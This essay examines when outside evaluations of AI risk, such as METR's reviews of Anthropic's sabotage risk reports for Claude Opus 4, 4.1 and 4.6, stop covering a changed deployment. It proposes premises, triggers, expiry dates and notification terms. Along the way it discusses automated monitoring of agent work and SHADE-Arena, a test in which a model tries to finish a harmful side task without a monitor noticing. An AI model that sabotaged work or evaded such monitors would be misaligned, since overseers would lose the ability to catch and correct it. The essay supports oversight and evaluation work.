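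### Which changes would leave the scope?

The number of customers is not on Anthropic's list. The report deals with sabotage, meaning harm that the model causes by itself, mainly inside Anthropic or a major government. If Anthropic had sold Opus 4 to 100 times as many people, the finding would still have applied, unless the new customers included a government that relied on the model for important decisions or a rival developer that used it on a large scale.

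Weakening a safeguard might take a deployment outside the finding's scope without setting off the listed trigger. In the summer of 2025, an automated supervisor checked 10% of the code edits and commands that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, produced for more than 90% of the company's employees. Switching it off would have removed one of Anthropic's "many forms of monitoring", but far more than 25 technical staff would still have seen the model's work in the ordinary course of their jobs. The trigger is only an example, so Anthropic could still have decided that the premise had failed, but an outsider who checked only the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

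Some triggers also depend on what Anthropic knows. Anthropic bans using Claude to develop competing frontier models, but privacy limits how well it can enforce the ban, so a rival could use Claude at scale for months before Anthropic found out. The premise would be false during that time, and nothing would prompt a review.

Anthropic showed how it would use the list by applying it to Claude Opus 4.1, a moderately improved model released before the report was finished. The company ran a lighter set of alignment tests, found no major new cause for concern, and concluded that the report covered the new model. METR agreed, relying partly on information that Anthropic had redacted.

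For five of the six premises in the table, Anthropic answered only that the release of Opus 4.1 had not changed anything. That may be right, but it only addresses whether the new model made a premise false. A premise could also have become false because a government had begun to rely on the old model in the meantime. To catch such changes, a developer would have to review the premises periodically, even when it has no new model to release.

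Anthropic also found that its report did not straightforwardly cover two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, and both were better at recognising tests. Anthropic thought the report would need at least minor revisions before it applied to them. It published this limit alongside the reassuring conclusion, which is some evidence that a developer can judge the scope of its own finding honestly.

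### How the list changed

Anthropic used a similar list, again of thirteen claims, in its 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It removed the claim about other AI developers using Claude at scale and added a claim that safeguards outside the model still worked. The new claim would come into doubt if a new model scored above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing.

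METR noticed the omission. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR only "mostly" agreed that the risk would be low for other models in scope, because the argument about rival developers would be much weaker if one of them were using Claude widely. Anthropic may have thought the premise mattered little, since it rated limited use by rivals as only a weak protection. METR had seen the earlier list and could compare the two, but a new evaluator with only the 2026 version might not have realised that anything was missing.

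Another premise became looser. In 2025, Anthropic considered small-scale use of an untested new model acceptable if there was "hands-on human oversight" of anything it did that could affect the real world. By 2026, the requirement was "meaningful oversight or monitoring", which an automated monitor might satisfy. Anthropic's staff were running agents more autonomously by then, so the new wording may just describe the company's practice better. Even so, the second report's scope could include conduct that the first report's excluded.

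METR separately reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, which it received on 11 February and 3 March. According to METR, Anthropic's revisions led it to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. It kept its objection about rival developers, and its overall conclusion stayed the same.

METR published both reviews and told readers to refer to the first, which covered the report as METR had originally received it. Each finding therefore applies to a particular version of the report, which makes it easy to see when one is out of date. But METR promised a further review only if the published text changed. Anthropic could have changed how it used Opus 4.6 without changing the report, and METR had not said what it would do in that case.

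### When later evidence helps

In May 2026, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR did not think the report adequately supported this. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff, and METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

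METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the original report. It agreed because Opus 4.6 had already been on sale for some time, nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in the most important fields, and METR's own tests suggested that it could not. The updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still calls the report's own support for the conclusion inadequate.

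A conclusion can be right even if the argument for it is poor, and evidence from after a model's release can supply the missing support. METR's view of the sabotage report depended partly on such evidence. METR would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Uneventful public use is better evidence about a model's capabilities than about its risk of causing rare disasters. Many customers would like to automate their research, and some would probably have publicized it if they had succeeded. But ten weeks without a catastrophic incident is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of about one every three weeks.

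This evidence comes from a product with particular safeguards and tools, so it would be a poor guide to the same model without them. An evaluator who uses it to renew a finding should add those conditions to the list of premises.

Later evidence can also count against a finding. According to rud.is, cybersecurity incidents led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating in August 2026. An evaluator who had agreed with the earlier rating would have had good reason to review it, even if access and safeguards had not changed. Surprising incidents should therefore trigger a review, as should changes of plan.

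### Testing the rules on four changes

An invented example shows how differently the rules can work. An evaluator calls the risk of misuse "low" if the expected number of extra successful attacks is below 0.01 per year. The developer gives a model to 500,000 people, and one in 100,000 of them attempts an attack each year. A classifier stops 99% of the attempts, and the model raises the chance that each remaining attempt succeeds by 2 percentage points. The estimate is 0.001 extra successful attacks per year, a tenth of the limit.

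The evaluator also has a capability finding, the uplift of 0.02, which it measured with the classifier off. In the second month, the developer makes one of these changes:

| Change | New estimate per year | Is the risk still "low"? | Does the capability finding still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access grows to 50 million people | 0.1 | No | Yes |
| The classifier stops 95% of attempts instead of 99% | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
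| New tools raise the uplift to 0.1 | 0.005 | Yes | No |
| Access shrinks to 50,000 people, with the same classifier | 0.0001 | Yes | Yes |

The capability finding still holds after three of the four changes, including the one that makes the risk unacceptable. New tools invalidate the capability finding, but the risk stays below the limit. An evaluator who publishes both findings should therefore give each its own status, because a single status for the whole report would be wrong in both cases.

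Automatic lapse gives a sensible result for the growth in access. For the other changes, the result depends on how the evaluator worded the premises. If a premise is that the classifier stops 99% of attempts, the finding lapses when the figure falls to 95%, although the risk is still low. If the premise is that the classifier stops at least 90%, which would keep the risk at the limit if nothing else changed, the finding stands. But it would then also stand after the classifier weakens and the new tools are added, which together raise the estimate to 0.025, more than twice the limit.

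With a six-month expiry date, readers would still see a "low" rating for four months after any of these changes, even though the model's estimated risk was ten times the limit. The permissive rule might leave the rating in place for years.

Named triggers work better if the evaluator bases them on the combined effect of all changes since the last assessment. A trigger set at a threefold rise in the estimate would start one review after the weaker classifier alone and another after the new tools. Each review might be short and end in reassurance, but the evaluator would begin the second knowing that the first change had already used half the margin.

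A badly chosen trigger can still miss a large change. One trigger in Anthropic's 2025 report was any new method that let a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 on one of the sabotage tests. In a version of SHADE-Arena that gave the model a hidden place to plan, Opus 4 succeeded 26% of the time and failed 74%, so a new method would have to raise the success rate above 63% to set off this trigger. A method that raised it to 60% would more than double the rate of successful sabotage without setting off this trigger, though it might set off one of the others.

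A narrower release usually needs no new assessment, since an estimate for 500,000 people is cautious for 50,000 of them. It makes sense to write the premise as a maximum ("no more than 500,000 people") so that a reduction doesn't make it false. But a developer may offer a smaller group the model without the classifier, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. In the example, removing the classifier for 50,000 ordinary users would raise the estimate to 0.01, ten times the original. The release would be safer than before only if the developer chose the users much more carefully.

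### What would lapse cost?

Repeating a full assessment can take a great deal of work. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work on Anthropic's pilot report, which ran to 60 pages and required information from hundreds of people. METR's review took about ten more weeks. Few organisations could do such a review, so a rule requiring one after every change to a classifier would use up their time on trivial cases.

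Updating a review can take much less time than writing the first one. METR took two weeks to draft its first review of the Opus 4.6 report. When Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, METR had an updated review ready the next day. The comparison is a little unfair because METR only had to consider new text, not a new deployment. Still, an evaluator who already knows the argument can often tell quickly whether a change affects it, which is a good reason to notify the original evaluator first.

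Making a developer wait for a review before widening access could also do harm. Security teams might get a useful model weeks late, and the developer might stop inviting outsiders to judge risk, since most of these evaluations are voluntary. Evaluators could respond by reporting only test scores, which don't lapse when premises change but don't show the public whether a release is safe.

A strict rule also gives developers an incentive to keep premises vague. A developer that wanted its finding to last would describe its monitoring as "extensive" instead of stating that it covers at least 90% of agent traffic, because a specific figure could quickly become false. An expiry date reduces this incentive, because the finding lapses on that date however vague its premises are. The evaluator can also refuse to base a conclusion on a premise if it can't imagine what would make that premise false.

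Developers usually judge their own changes. Anthropic's treatment of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 suggests that they don't always decide in their own favour, but one example from a pilot with no direct commercial consequences is weak evidence. Independent auditors, like those Illinois will require from 2028, could compare the list of premises with company records without redoing the assessment. Even an audit that came too late to prevent harm would make it riskier for a company to keep quiet about a change.

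### What terms would make it workable?

Evaluators and developers could deal with most of these problems in the agreement they sign before testing starts. It should first require a public list of the critical premises, with numbers and dates where possible. Confidentiality needn't prevent this. In its review of the pilot report, METR published the ten assumptions it had asked Anthropic to confirm, although it could not publish the answers. METR also asked Anthropic to let its own employees see the answers, so they could notice errors. A similar arrangement after the review would help catch changes, because the people who loosen a classifier or give an agent new permissions may not know that an outside finding depends on them.

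The developer should also have a duty to notify the evaluator of changes. It could give notice before planned changes, such as a public launch, and within a few days of discovering others, such as a leak or a monitoring failure. The duty should cover every change on the list, including those the developer considers harmless, because otherwise the developer would be deciding the question the evaluator is supposed to answer. The evaluator could dismiss most notices in an hour.

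The evaluator then has to be able to tell the public. METR disclosed that Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report but didn't use it. METR also said it hoped to limit such rights to redactions in future. Vetoing a notice that a finding's status has changed would be especially harmful, because the old finding would stay in circulation and continue to reassure people. The notice could be as short as "our finding of 3 March does not cover the current deployment", which reveals no trade secrets. If that would give away an unannounced product, the evaluator could publish the notice on the day of the launch.

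During a review, the finding needs an interim status. "Under review" could mean that the finding still describes the deployment as of a stated date, but that nobody should rely on it for the changed deployment. The agreement should also set a deadline, perhaps 30 days, after which the finding lapses unless the evaluator has renewed it. The deadline gives the developer a reason to cooperate, since it could otherwise keep a finding under review indefinitely by answering questions slowly. An overworked evaluator might miss the deadline through no fault of the developer's, but the damage would be limited because a lapse does not by itself forbid the developer to release anything.
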